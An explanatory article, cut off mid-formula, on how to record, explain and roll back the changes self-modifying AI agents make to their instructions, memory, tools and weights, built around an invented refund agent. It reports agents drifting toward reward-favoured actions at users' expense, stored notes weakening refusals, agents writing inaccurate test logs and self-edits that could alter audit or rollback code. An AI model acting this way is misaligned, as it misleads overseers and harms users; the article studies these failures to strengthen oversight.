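# Explaining and Questioning the Changes a Self-Modifying AI Makes to Itself

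## What a self-modifying system changes and who needs to understand it

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to what determines its own behaviour. Most current examples are agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Each agent runs inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and that runs and scores its work. An agent may rewrite its instructions after repeated failures, store notes for later tasks, write itself a new tool, or generate data that its own model then trains on. Some agents also rewrite the procedure they use to make later changes.

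This makes things harder for anyone who has to vouch for the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a permissions problem, in which an operator grants authority to one configuration of an agent and the next call may come from one with materially different capabilities. The operator can't judge whether the old permission still fits unless someone can explain what changed and why.

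### What counts as a self-change

A self-change is a lasting change that an AI system makes or proposes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights. Weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can read them as text. One or more accepted self-changes produce a successor, the next version of the system. A successor's lineage is the chain of earlier versions and changes that led to it.

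The word "lasting" excludes most of the ways a language model adapts. A model told that its user likes short answers will give them until the conversation ends. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) classes this as adaptation without permanent change to the model, and contrasts it with methods in which a model's self-edits trigger immediate further training and leave persistent changes in the weights. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A reminder to run the tests is a temporary adjustment if it is used only for the current submission, but a self-change if the agent stores it, even with identical wording, in the prompt that every later task loads.

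The phrase "makes to itself" is harder to define because its meaning depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Koch (2026) argues in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that a model does not modify itself when an external trainer alters it. If the system includes both the model and its training program, however, the same event may count as self-modification. Koch adds that widening the boundary only changes which object we are discussing and gives the original model no new power. A claim that a system "improves itself" therefore means little until its makers state which parts belong to the system.

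Under this definition, engineers who write a new prompt or ship a retrained model are making an ordinary update, even if an agent could have produced the same file. Pu and colleagues allow for a person who signs off on changes the system proposed, so human approval does not turn a self-change into an ordinary update. AI-led research inside companies is hard to classify because a model does part of the work on its own replacement.

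### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints and pay refunds of up to €50. The agent follows a rules file, in which rule 7 reads: "Refund a damaged item once the customer has sent a photo." Every Sunday the agent scores the week's conversations on customer ratings and refund costs, then proposes edits to its own rules. One Sunday it finds that customers who got refunds without sending a photo left better ratings, so it rewrites rule 7: "Refund a damaged item on the customer's word. Ask for a photo only if the customer has claimed before." Ratings go up, but false claims may go up too. An honest customer who receives a second damaged item must also now send a photo, while someone claiming for the first time doesn't have to.

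*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a service agent's memory links refunds with good feedback and the agent starts to offer refunds that nobody requested. To test the general pattern, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them, and gave these to seven leading models of the time. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action with the best past record at the expense of the user or the business. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the figure measures how susceptible the models were and is weak evidence of how often this happens in real use.

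### The layers, from most to least readable

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) sorts what can change in a long-running agent into five layers. Pretraining gives the model its basic abilities, and post-training alignment shapes its defaults and refusals. Both are largely starting conditions for a deployed agent. The other three layers can change while the agent is in use: self-narrative (the files that state the agent's role and rules), memory, and weight-level adaptation. The paper's central observation is that the more a layer influences behaviour, the harder it is to inspect. The scheme lacks separate categories for tools and code and for the improvement procedure, and both need to be added.

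Changes to written instructions are the easiest to follow, because anyone at the shop can compare the old rule 7 with the new one. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system in which the agent revises only its operating rules and the model stays constant. A revision becomes permanent only if it passes an admission gate, a check the agent cannot edit.

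A person can read the entries in a system's memory without being able to tell how much they will affect its behaviour. The refund agent, for example, could leave rule 7 unchanged but accumulate three hundred notes about happy customers who never sent a photo. Shao and colleagues measured the effect of stored notes on a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which distilled strategies from three rounds of software-repair tasks without any change to its weights. In a safety test, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of having extra text in view. Either way, someone reading the bug-fixing strategies would have had little reason to expect these results.

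Understanding changes to tools and code takes programming skill and time. In one respect these changes are easier to understand than changes to memory, because a programmer who works through a script can often tell what it will do. The difficulty is how much a single change can allow the system to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a coding agent that installs a package can from then on do anything the package can do. In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents built on leading 2025 models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases, and failed to identify and reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

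Changes to a model's weights can't be read as text. Suppose the shop lets the agent train each month on its best-rated conversations. This produces a weight update, the difference between the model's weights before and after training, which contains no readable statement about photos. The agent gradually stops applying Rule 7, even though the rule's wording in the file hasn't changed. Tallam distinguishes changing the self-narrative, which alters the instruction, from changing the weights, which alters the interpreter of that instruction.

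The improvement procedure is the part of a system that decides how its later self-changes are proposed, tested and kept. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls a system self-referential when it can change parts of this update function. In the shop, the agent might change its Sunday review to score conversations on ratings alone and ignore the cost of refunds. That edit could be a single readable line of code, but its effects would be harder to inspect because they consist of future rule changes that nobody has seen yet.

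### Putting numbers on the problem

Tallam condenses the argument into a score for each layer, the governance load:

$$g = \frac{\mu \, c \, (1 - r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects later behaviour, $r$ is how easily people can reverse a change, and $o$ is how easily they can observe it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\varepsilon$, which she sets at 0.05, keeps the load finite when $o$ is close to zero. The load rises when a layer changes more often or affects later behaviour more strongly, and when its changes are harder to reverse or observe.

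| Layer | $\mu$ | $c$ | $r$ | $o$ | Load $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions (self-narrative) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For memory, the sum is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.364, and dividing by 0.60 gives a load of 0.61. For weights, the sum is 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.18, and dividing by 0.20 gives a load of 0.90. In this example, weights have the higher load even though they change far less often than memory.

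Tallam chose the input values for illustration and says the score is a conceptual tool, not a calibrated one. The ranking is also sensitive to these values. She gives pretrained weights an observability of 0.25. If the adapted weights had that value instead of 0.15, their load would drop to 0.60, the same as memory's. Any reasonable choice of values would still leave a gap between those two layers and the written instructions.

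Her claim about influence also needs some qualification. In her own small experiment, editing an agent's self-description raised a judge model's rating of how decisive and caveat-free the agent's answers were from 2.0 to 7.0, the top of the scale. So the most readable layer can have a large effect. But a reviewer can find that edit in seconds, whereas an equally large shift in the weights would be visible only in the agent's behaviour.

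### A system that edits its own improvement procedure

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can revise its own improvement procedure. Its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, was a coding agent that rewrote its own code, but a fixed, human-written step determined where it looked for improvements. A hyperagent is a single editable Python program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including the meta agent's own code. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring. The parent writes a modified copy of itself, and the system scores the copy and adds it to the archive.

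Over many rounds the program added features to itself that nobody had specified, including a tracker that compared scores across generations and a persistent memory that stored diagnoses of what had gone wrong, such as a note that the previous round's changes had over-corrected. To test whether the improvement procedure itself had got better, the researchers took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze them, and used them to produce agents for a new task, grading olympiad mathematics. In 50 rounds they raised the test score by 0.620, compared with 0.100 for the evolved task agents paired with the original meta agent. Part of the larger gain probably came from learning to format an answer, since the starting agent scored zero for getting the format wrong.

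The underlying language model never changed, and in the main experiments neither did the selection of parents or the evaluation. Koch separates the mechanism that modifies a system from the criterion that judges the result. In these terms, Hyperagents could revise the mechanism but not the criterion. This makes the lineage easier to follow, because a score from round 80 measures the same thing as a score from round 3. By contrast, when the refund agent drops costs from its Sunday review, its scores before and after the edit are no longer comparable.

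### Transparency, explanation and control

Pu and colleagues are right to distinguish transparency, explanation and control, which people often use loosely to mean the same thing. A change is transparent if people can inspect the facts about it. It has an explanation if a given reader can understand those facts. A reader has control if they can use what they know to block the change, stop the system or correct it, and the action has its intended effect.

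Any of these can exist without the others. Zhang and colleagues logged and published the prompts, tool calls, code changes, failures and scores from their experiments, but also warned that such systems could come to change far faster than humans can audit or interpret. There would then be a full record of changes that nobody had understood. A customer who reads that repeat claimants must now send a photo understands the new rule but can do nothing about it. A shop manager who restores last month's rules file has some control but no explanation. Even that control may be limited, since Tallam found that restoring old instructions while keeping the memory brought back only part of the old behaviour.

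Koch distinguishes what a system can represent about itself from what an outsider can inspect, since an engineer may read a configuration file that the agent has no representation of. The refund agent's answer to "why did you change rule 7?" may therefore be wrong, and is evidence to check against the stored facts.

A change explanation, then, is an account *for a stated reader* of what a self-change did, why it was made and what it is expected to affect. For the refund agent the readers are these:

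- The operator, here the shop, needs to know whether the agent now running is still the one it authorised, and what the agent can do today that it could not do before.
- The reviewer, an employee who accepts or rejects the Sunday edits, asks what exactly would change, what evidence supports it and what it might break. Pu and colleagues add a check that is easy to forget: whether the change that went into the running system is the one that passed review.
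- An outside auditor wants to reconstruct how rule 7 reached its present form without taking the shop's word for it.
- The user wants to know whether the agent will now treat them differently, and who can look at their case again.
- A regulator asks whether the changed system still falls within what the law or an earlier approval permits, and who must answer for any harm and put it right.

A comparison of the old and new wording gives the reviewer a good start but is nearly useless to the customer, who needs one sentence explaining why the shop now asks for a photo. The auditor may care less about rule 7 than about the twenty edits before it.

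## Recording each change so that it can be traced and undone

An auditor can reconstruct how the refund agent's rule 7 came to its current wording only if the shop stored the facts about each change when it was made. Those facts are the change record. Pu and colleagues expect reviewers to be able to identify what changed and why it was accepted, and to correct or reverse changes after many have accumulated across successors.

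In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, later versions of a self-modifying AI inherited a fault from an earlier one. The system, Hyperagents, received benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates, and its meta agent added a standing instruction to skip the check on a website's security certificate. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Someone who inspects only the latest version finds a strange instruction and no record of where it came from. To trace it to the contaminated tasks, they need to know which version added it and what that version had been working on.

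### The fields of a change record

For the edit to rule 7, an adequate record might look like this (the details are as invented as the shop):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Rules file, rule 7 |
| Before and after states | Full old wording and full new wording |
| Proposing version | Agent version 31, using version 4 of the Sunday review |
| Trigger | Customers who got refunds without a photo left better ratings |
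| Evidence | Ratings and refund costs for the week, test results, links to the conversations |
| Approver | Name of the employee, date and time |
| Dependencies | Photo-upload tool, memory notes about photos |
| Rollback point | Rules file and memory as they stood before the edit |

A change often can't be undone without a record of the state before it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The new configuration contains only the 60, so the record has to include the 30. It also has to show whether the setting existed before the change, because if it didn't, undoing the change means deleting the setting.

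The trigger and the evidence need separate fields, because a pattern in the ratings may justify drafting a new rule but not keeping it. The record should also identify the version that proposed the edit, since the Sunday review can itself change, and edits from a review that ignored costs should be rechecked. Dependencies are the hardest field to fill because a note in the agent's memory can rely on a rule without mentioning it.

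### An event log that can be replayed

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program for running agents. ActiveGraph treats the log as primary and computes the agent's current state from it, whereas most agent frameworks write a log alongside the real work.

Each event in the log has an identifier, a type, content, the actor that produced it, a pointer to the event that caused it, if any, and a time. Events can be added to the log but not changed or removed. A new event triggers any code whose conditions it meets. That code may call a model or a tool, and its results go into the log as new events. A change to the agent's rules is also logged as an event, so a reader could start from rule 7 and follow the pointers back to the Sunday review. In the demonstration included with the program, an agent researches three companies for an investor and produces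 671 events, including 103 model calls. Each claim the agent extracts links to its supporting evidence and to the model request that produced it.

To replay a run, the program rebuilds the state from the first event onwards. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, so the program stores every response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full request, and reuses the response when the same request comes up in a replay. In strict mode it also re-runs the agent's code and stops at the first event that differs from the log. For this to work, the code must not read the clock or draw random numbers directly. The program detects a violation only when a replay or a copied run diverges, which is a reason to run replays routinely rather than wait for an audit.

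A successful strict replay shows that the log is complete enough to reproduce the run, but not that the model would answer the same way again. The pointers identify the event that triggered a step, but they don't show what inside the model led to the words it produced.

Nakajima's more ambitious proposal is to use the log to test changes. A user can fork a run, which means copying the log up to a chosen event, altering something and continuing from there. If the change comes at step 150 of a 200-step run, the first 149 steps need no new model calls. The shop could fork the agent just before the edit to rule 7 and compare the two versions. However, the log contains no customer replies to questions the agent never asked, so the shop would still need simulated customers or a live trial. Nakajima says that the paper neither builds nor measures a self-improving agent.

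### Versioned components

*Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind Hyperagents) organises the record by component. Its protocol covers prompts, agents, tools, environments and memory, but not the training of weights. Each component has a registration record with its name, version, implementation, settings and a description of how other parts may call it. A marker shows whether the system may edit the component.

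A change goes through five steps. The system reflects on a trace of its recent work to find what went wrong, selects a component to change, drafts a new version, evaluates the draft, and commits it if the evaluation is favourable. The old version stays active until the commit, and a rejected draft must leave it untouched. The system may not rewrite the traces as part of an edit.

One of the paper's cases shows why the record has to include additions as well as edits. The system needed to total figures from a spreadsheet, but the built-in agent it might have adapted was frozen, so it registered a new agent instead. The marker worked as intended, but a reviewer who checked only the frozen agent would have found no changes.

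The evidence field should state who or what evaluated the change. In the paper's science and mathematics tests, a separate call to the same model judged the answer without seeing the correct one. If a record lists such a change as "passed", that means only that the model approved its own work.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a version number doesn't guarantee that a component will be restored successfully. The active settings, the version record and the parts that use the component must return to the same version together. Their published cases include only accepted changes, so they don't show whether the protocol can recover from a bad one.

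### An archive of parents and descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that preceded Hyperagents, keeps whole agents in an archive. Sah and colleagues describe it as an evolving population of self-modified coding agents that retains modifications according to how well the resulting agents perform. As in Hyperagents, the archive links each agent to its parent, so comparing their code shows the edit.

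Returning to an earlier version is easy in this design, because every ancestor in the archive is a complete agent that can run again. The archive is less useful for explaining changes. If a child differs from its parent in a dozen places, a reader can't tell from one score which difference helped. No person approves the individual changes either, since the score is used instead.

An archive suits a research project that searches through many candidates. Versioned components suit the shop better, because its reviewer has to decide about one rule at a time. The shop should also record which version of the rules handled each conversation, as the event log does.

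### Keeping the system out of its own record

All three designs depend on the record being accurate. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine reported that its agents sometimes produced inaccurate test logs. If such a log goes into the evidence field, a reviewer may approve a change because of tests that never ran.

The remedy is to have a program outside the system's control record what it observes. Sah and colleagues built a check of this kind. Their agent declares which parts of the harness a change will affect. The harness checks the declaration by comparing its own state before and after the change and examining the trace of what ran, and it rejects the change if it finds an effect that the agent left out. In a test, the harness caught all 300 declarations from which the researchers had removed at least one affected part, and it raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones. The harness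 checks only the parts of the system that it tracks, so it would miss a change made through an outside program.

An outside program can fill in most of the table's fields this way, including the component, the before and after states, the version and the time. It can't observe the agent's reason for the edit, but the record can include the reason the agent gives if it is labeled as the agent's own statement.

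Besides write access, routine maintenance can endanger the record. In the Autogenesis software, a cleanup command erases stored prompt configurations together with their history, and the protocol depends on a trustworthy version store but doesn't supply one. Pu and colleagues add that if the improvement procedure can alter the auditing or rollback procedures, later changes may undermine oversight. The system should therefore have no permission to edit or delete the record, or to change the code that restores earlier versions.

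An outside auditor also worries that the shop itself could rewrite the record. Tallam faced a small version of this problem in her research. She fixed the decision rule for one study in a private repository two days before running the study, but acknowledged that readers had only her word for the date until she deposited the files in a public archive. For her next study, she planned to send a hash of the plan to a public timestamp service in advance. The shop could send a hash of its change record to such a service every week. An auditor could then check that nobody had altered an old entry, and the shop wouldn't have to publish any customer data.

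### Restoring the instructions while the memory stays

A good record lets people restore an old version, but the old behaviour may not return with it. Tallam's rollback experiment is the most direct evidence here on whether it does. She gave an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini a self-description with instructions to answer carefully and acknowledge uncertainty openly. In an edited version, the instructions were to give short, decisive answers with few caveats. In two of the four conditions, the agent also had memory from a training phase in which users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence and the agent decided what to store.

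The agent then answered five workplace questions, such as whether to release a security patch on incomplete data or how to handle a suspicious payment. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly each answer showed the decisive style and how well it matched the agent's self-description at the time.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
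| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the careful description brought the score down from 7.0 to 5.4, when a full return would have brought it to 2.0. The share of the shift that remained was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

Anyone reading the restored file would have believed the agent was careful again. The experiment was very small, with five hand-written tasks, one family of models and scores from a single judge model. The 0.68 figure is a reason to test for the effect elsewhere, but a poor estimate of its usual size.

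According to Tallam, the memory formed under the edited description carried the decisive style forward. The reverted and control conditions had the same self-description and differed only in the memory, so the memory probably made the difference, though it's less clear how. The agent may have followed lessons stored in its notes, or the extra text may have changed its answers regardless of what the notes contained.

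Her second study gives some support to the less interesting explanation. It used two models from different companies, ten tasks and no judge, and measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the control answer. After the old description was restored, the remaining distance was on average 0.78 of the earlier shift for one model and 0.80 for the other. But the memory in this study was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers that included nothing about how to handle the tasks. Tallam concludes that the study doesn't establish memory as the mechanism. She planned a larger study of 2,700 answers that would add a condition with the memory cleared and another with neutral filler text.

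She also notes that when the weights haven't changed, restoring the description *and* clearing the memory gives the model exactly the same input as before. The shop's agent can therefore be fully restored, as long as its tools are also the same, but it loses everything useful it has stored since.

### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

Operators usually want to remove one bad change and keep the good ones that came after it. Sah and colleagues tested whether changes an AI makes to itself can be removed this way. They had a model, gpt-oss-120b, write one modification to an agent's harness for each of 600 tasks. The modification did what the task required in 478 cases, but 197 of those (41%) failed a recovery check.

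To check the recovery steps the model wrote, the harness saves the values it will need, applies the change, runs the steps, and compares the result with the original state. It repeats this from many starting states, because an undo that works in one may fail in another. For instance, deleting a newly registered tool undoes the registration only if no tool of that name existed before.

Failures were concentrated in certain parts of the harness. Of the 100 middleware tasks, 75 failed the check, while none of the 100 configuration tasks did. Middleware is a chain of steps that every request passes through in order, so removing a step cleanly requires knowing its position. The original recovery commands had no way to handle this, and the model fixed none of the 197 failed changes, even with feedback on its failures for up to four attempts. After the researchers added commands for ordered lists,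 files, event listeners and network connections, the model fixed 180.

So most of these changes were reversible in principle, but the harness had no way to reverse them. Whoever builds the harness is responsible for deciding which components the agent may change and for providing a way to undo changes to each. The high rescue rate may not carry over to other models. On 48 of the cases that needed the new commands, gpt-oss-120b rescued 47 and a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, rescued 18.

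A simpler method did better in a direct comparison. The researchers made a change, then a second, legitimate change, and tried to undo only the first. The second change affected a different part of the harness in 300 tasks and the same part in another 300.

- Restoring a full snapshot of the earlier state failed every time, because it wiped out the second change as well.
- Restoring only the values that the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 tasks when the second change was elsewhere, and in 159 when it was in the same part.
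- The recovery programs written by the model succeeded in 243 and 131 tasks. They never worked where the simpler method had failed.

Saving the values that a change alters is the better choice for rules, settings and anything else a program can copy and restore. Sah and colleagues intend their method for changes that copying can't reverse, but they haven't yet shown that it does better on those changes.

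The drop from 300 to 159 matters for the shop because edits tend to collect in the same place. If an employee changes rule 8 on Monday and the shop wants to restore the old wording of rule 7 on Thursday, doing so may disrupt the change to rule 8, so someone should review the two rules together first. An archive of whole agents has the same problem as a full snapshot, because going back to an ancestor discards everything its descendants learned.

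### What a rollback leaves in the world

Restoring rule 7 doesn't bring back the money the shop paid on false claims. Sah and colleagues exclude outside services from their model and say that irreversible effects need compensation, meaning a new action that makes up for the old one. The other designs have the same limit. Autogenesis can't undo completed external actions. In ActiveGraph, a tool that changes the outside world has already done so by the time anyone replays the log.

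Repairing those effects starts with a list of what the agent did under the bad rule, so each conversation needs a record of the version that handled it. Dates alone aren't reliable, because committing a new version in Autogenesis doesn't automatically switch agents that are in the middle of a task. Some conversations on the Sunday of the edit may have finished under the old rule.

The shop can use the list to treat people differently according to what happened to them. It can reopen the case of an honest customer whose refund failed because there was no second photo. It will probably write off small payments to people who may have lied, since it can't prove that they did. A rollback can't make these decisions, so the record should keep them separately, with the name of the person responsible for each.

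### The cost in storage and privacy

Small text changes take up little space. In tests by Sah and colleagues, a full snapshot averaged 1,165 bytes, and a copy of only the values a change touched averaged 178 bytes. Those figures come from a small test harness, and saved copies of a model's weights are far larger. Event logs grow large because they hold every response from every model and tool. Nakajima notes that replay also gets slower as the log grows, and that ActiveGraph has to replay a run of a million events in full because it can't yet condense older events.

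Privacy is the harder problem, because the evidence for the edit to rule 7 consists of customers' conversations, some with photos of their homes. The saved "before" state can be just as sensitive. If a customer asks the shop to delete a note about them and the agent removes it from memory, a carelessly designed change record will still contain the note as the "before" value. Sah and colleagues recommend encryption, access controls, redaction and a limited storage period for such values. Zhang and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to decide what to capture, redact, keep and delete.

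These duties conflict with exact replay. ActiveGraph finds a stored response by the hash of the whole request, so removing a customer's name from a request changes the hash and the program can no longer find the response. A log that keeps everything is also hard to reconcile with a duty to delete.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the change record for years and delete the underlying conversations early. The record can be short, containing the wording of each rule, the version numbers, the approver and summary figures such as average ratings. The conversations behind those figures can be kept in a separate store with tighter access and a set deletion date. Any review that depends on them has to take place before that date.

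## Writing an explanation of a change to instructions, memory or code

The change record for rule 7 contains the old wording, the new wording and the facts about the edit. A program can compare the two wordings and mark every word that differs. The employee who must accept or reject the edit needs more than the marked differences, because a small change in wording can change behaviour a lot.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model rewrote its own instruction sheet after seeing one question it had got wrong. The original sheet was sound, and it told the model to finish with a line "of the form" Answer, followed by the answer. Across 27 rewrites, the average score on 180 reasoning questions fell by 19 percentage points. More than half of the new failures were due to the format of the answer. For example,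 some rewrites dropped the words "of the form", and the model began to wrap its answers in tags that the scoring program didn't accept. A reviewer comparing the two sheets would have seen that those three words were gone but had little reason to object.

With code, the comparison is often too long to be useful, and it works better to describe what the agent now does. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a coding agent's successive self-edits this way. One edit tells the agent to read the existing tests and code outlines before writing anything. A later one splits the work into a planning phase and a writing phase that ends with a checklist. Someone who has never seen the code can follow these descriptions, but a reviewer would also want to know why the agent made each edit and what the edit might have made worse.

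### A poor and a good explanation of rule 7

Suppose the refund agent submits this with its edit (the explanations and figures are invented):

> Rule 7 now makes refunds faster and fairer for customers. The agent asks for photos only when needed. Customer satisfaction should improve.

All of this may be true, but the reviewer can't use it to assess the change. The word "needed" hides that the agent will treat people differently if they have claimed before. There is no evidence to check, and almost any result would count as an improvement in satisfaction.

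A good explanation for the same reviewer might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What changes? | On a customer's first damage claim, the agent pays without asking for a photo. From the second claim on, it asks for one. The old rule required a photo from everyone. |
| What prompted the change? | Staff excused 40 of last week's 200 damage claimants from sending a photo. Those 40 rated the service 4.6 out of 5 on average. The other 160 rated it 4.1. |
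| What is the suspected cause? | Customers dislike having to send photos. But staff chose whom to excuse, so the two groups may differ in other ways. |
| What else did the agent consider? | Dropping the photo for everyone, which would remove the only check on repeat claims. Dropping it for items under €15, which would help only 24 of the 200 customers. |
| What should be different? | Within four weeks, photo requests fall from 80% of damage claims to about 15%, the average rating for these claims rises from 4.2 to at least 4.4, and weekly refund costs rise by no more than 10%. |
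| What should stay the same? | The €50 limit, refunds for missing parcels, and payment to repeat claimants who send a photo. |
| What did nobody test? | Whether false claims increase once people learn that a first claim needs no photo. What happens to customers who can't take one. |
| How can the shop undo it? | Restore the rules and memory saved before the edit. The shop will do this if costs rise by more than 10%. Money already paid out won't come back. |

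Most of these facts come from the record. The explanation adds a suspected cause, a comparison with other options, predictions and gaps in the testing, all of which give the reviewer specific points to dispute. For example, she might point out that staff probably excused the friendliest customers from sending a photo, and ask for a week's trial in which customers are chosen at random to send one.

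### The failure behind a change

An explanation should distinguish "prompted by this failure" from "fixes this failure", because readers easily take the first to mean the second. An analysis by He of logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine shows why this matters. The system usually picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random, has a model read the log and propose an improvement, and has a coding agent build it. In 145 such edits, the new version solved the task that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign in the logs that the edits were aimed at the failures that prompted them. The edits can still be useful, since the system asks for general improvements, but someone has to rerun the failed task before the explanation can claim a fix.

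The suspected cause deserves the same caution. In another part of the experiment, He planted a bad rule that told the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In 12 separate cases, the model then saw one of these failures and had to diagnose it. In six of them, it wrongly concluded that it had not followed the rule. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem, and two stated the bad rule more firmly. These are few cases from one small model, and an AI assistant classified the diagnoses. Still, the mistake is easy to make, and a reviewer who can open the original conversation next to the diagnosis has a chance of catching it.

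### Why this change and not another

A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" The reviewer who asks why the agent rewrote rule 7 probably has an alternative in mind, such as keeping the photo requirement for expensive items. "Customers dislike sending photos" doesn't help her, because it supports both options equally. The options differ in that the price-based rule would help only 24 of 200 customers.

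An agent can honestly describe the options it rejected only if the harness has kept them. Harnesses often discard them. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the diagnosis prompt asks a model to list potential improvements and choose one to plan in detail, but the coding agent receives only the chosen suggestion and a description of the problem. Saving the whole list, with a line explaining each rejection, would add almost no overhead.

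Software engineers worked on related questions before language-model agents existed. Self-adaptive software monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own settings or structure while it runs. For example, a web service might add servers because traffic is rising. A common framework is the MAPE-K loop, in which the software monitors, analyses, plans and executes, using a shared store of knowledge. The loop is also a reasonable outline for an explanation, which would state what the system observed, what it concluded, which options it weighed, what it did, and which goals and assumptions it relied on.

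De Lemos and Grześ (2019), in *Self-adaptive Artificial Intelligence*, propose using explanations inside such a loop. They separate interpretability, which concerns what a model has learned in general, from explainability, which concerns its decision on a particular example. They suggest that a system could use both to adjust its own model when the incoming data shifts, without retraining from scratch. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, and the explanations are mainly for the control loop.

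*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents a software library that produces "what if" explanations for human readers. Given a decision, the library searches for a similar situation in which the system would have decided differently. One method identifies what would have had to be different in the past, and another identifies what could still happen to change the decision. Both kinds of explanation make sense for rule 7. The agent might have kept the photo rule if the excused customers had cost the shop more, and it might bring the rule back if costs go up next month.

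Gajcin and colleagues tested four methods on a simulated bike-sharing network, where a trained program moves bikes between five stations. Each method found an alternative situation for 99% of 100 chosen decisions. But 18% of the alternatives from one method were impossible because they broke limits such as the number of bikes a station can hold. The other three methods searched only situations the simulation could reach, and all of their alternatives were possible, though they took 35 to 191 seconds each. The options listed for rule 7 should likewise be ones the shop could have adopted, because comparing the chosen rule with an impossible one makes it look good but isn't very informative.

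Contrast can also expose a weak reason. Three different failures, from two code repositories, led the Darwin Gödel Machine to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. None of these failures explains the proposal on its own, because the system would probably have made it without that failure.

### Expected effects as predictions

A good explanation says how each expected effect will be measured, how large it should be and when it should appear. If the agent writes this down before the edit goes live, it can't later pick whichever number happened to rise. The shop also knows in advance which result would count against the edit.

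*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises a coding agent's harness over ten rounds. Every edit must come with an entry that names the evidence of failure, the inferred cause, the fix, the tasks the edit should repair and the tasks it might break. After the next round of tests, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that didn't work. The editing agent has no write access to the program that checks the results. On 89 command-line tasks, the coding agent's success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

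Because the predictions were specific, the researchers could also measure how good they were:

| Prediction | Predicted tasks where it came true | Actual cases the agent had predicted | Same two figures for random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit will fix this task | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% and 10.6% |
| The edit may break this task | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% and 5.4% |

The agent foresaw about half of the repairs but only one in nine of the breakages. So an agent is least able to fill in the row "What should stay the same?" by itself. The shop should supply a list of protected cases, meaning tasks the agent already handles well, and retest them after every edit, whether or not the agent expects trouble.

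This matters because an edit can break almost as many tasks as it repairs. In He's logs, a typical edit by the Darwin Gödel Machine repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. An explanation that reports only the net gain of one task leaves out nearly all of these changes. He recommends reporting three results separately: whether the edit repaired the failure that prompted it, whether it helped with related failures, and how it changed the overall score on tasks that played no part in the edit. For rule 7, these results would cover the customers who complained about photos, all other damage claims, and a fresh sample of the shop's conversations.

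A prediction also applies only to the version the agent had when it made the prediction. When Lin and colleagues added the new memory, tools and middleware to the original harness one at a time, the separate gains added up to 11.1 percentage points. The full set of changes, which also included a new system prompt, gained only 7.3 points, partly because several components made the agent repeat the same checks. If the shop accepts three edits on one Sunday, it can't rely on the sum of the three predicted improvements, and it will struggle to tell which edit caused a bad result.

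### What HGM-Dual records with each edit

Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *HGM-Dual*, describe a system that attaches a short account of the consequences to every edit it keeps. It improves agents that plan trips and fill shopping carts, where one closed museum or invalid coupon can spoil an otherwise correct plan. A separate model edits the agent's prompts, tools and workflow. The record for each edit has five parts:

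$$\zeta = (d,\; u,\; \Delta \hat{J},\; \Delta \mathbf{f},\; b)$$

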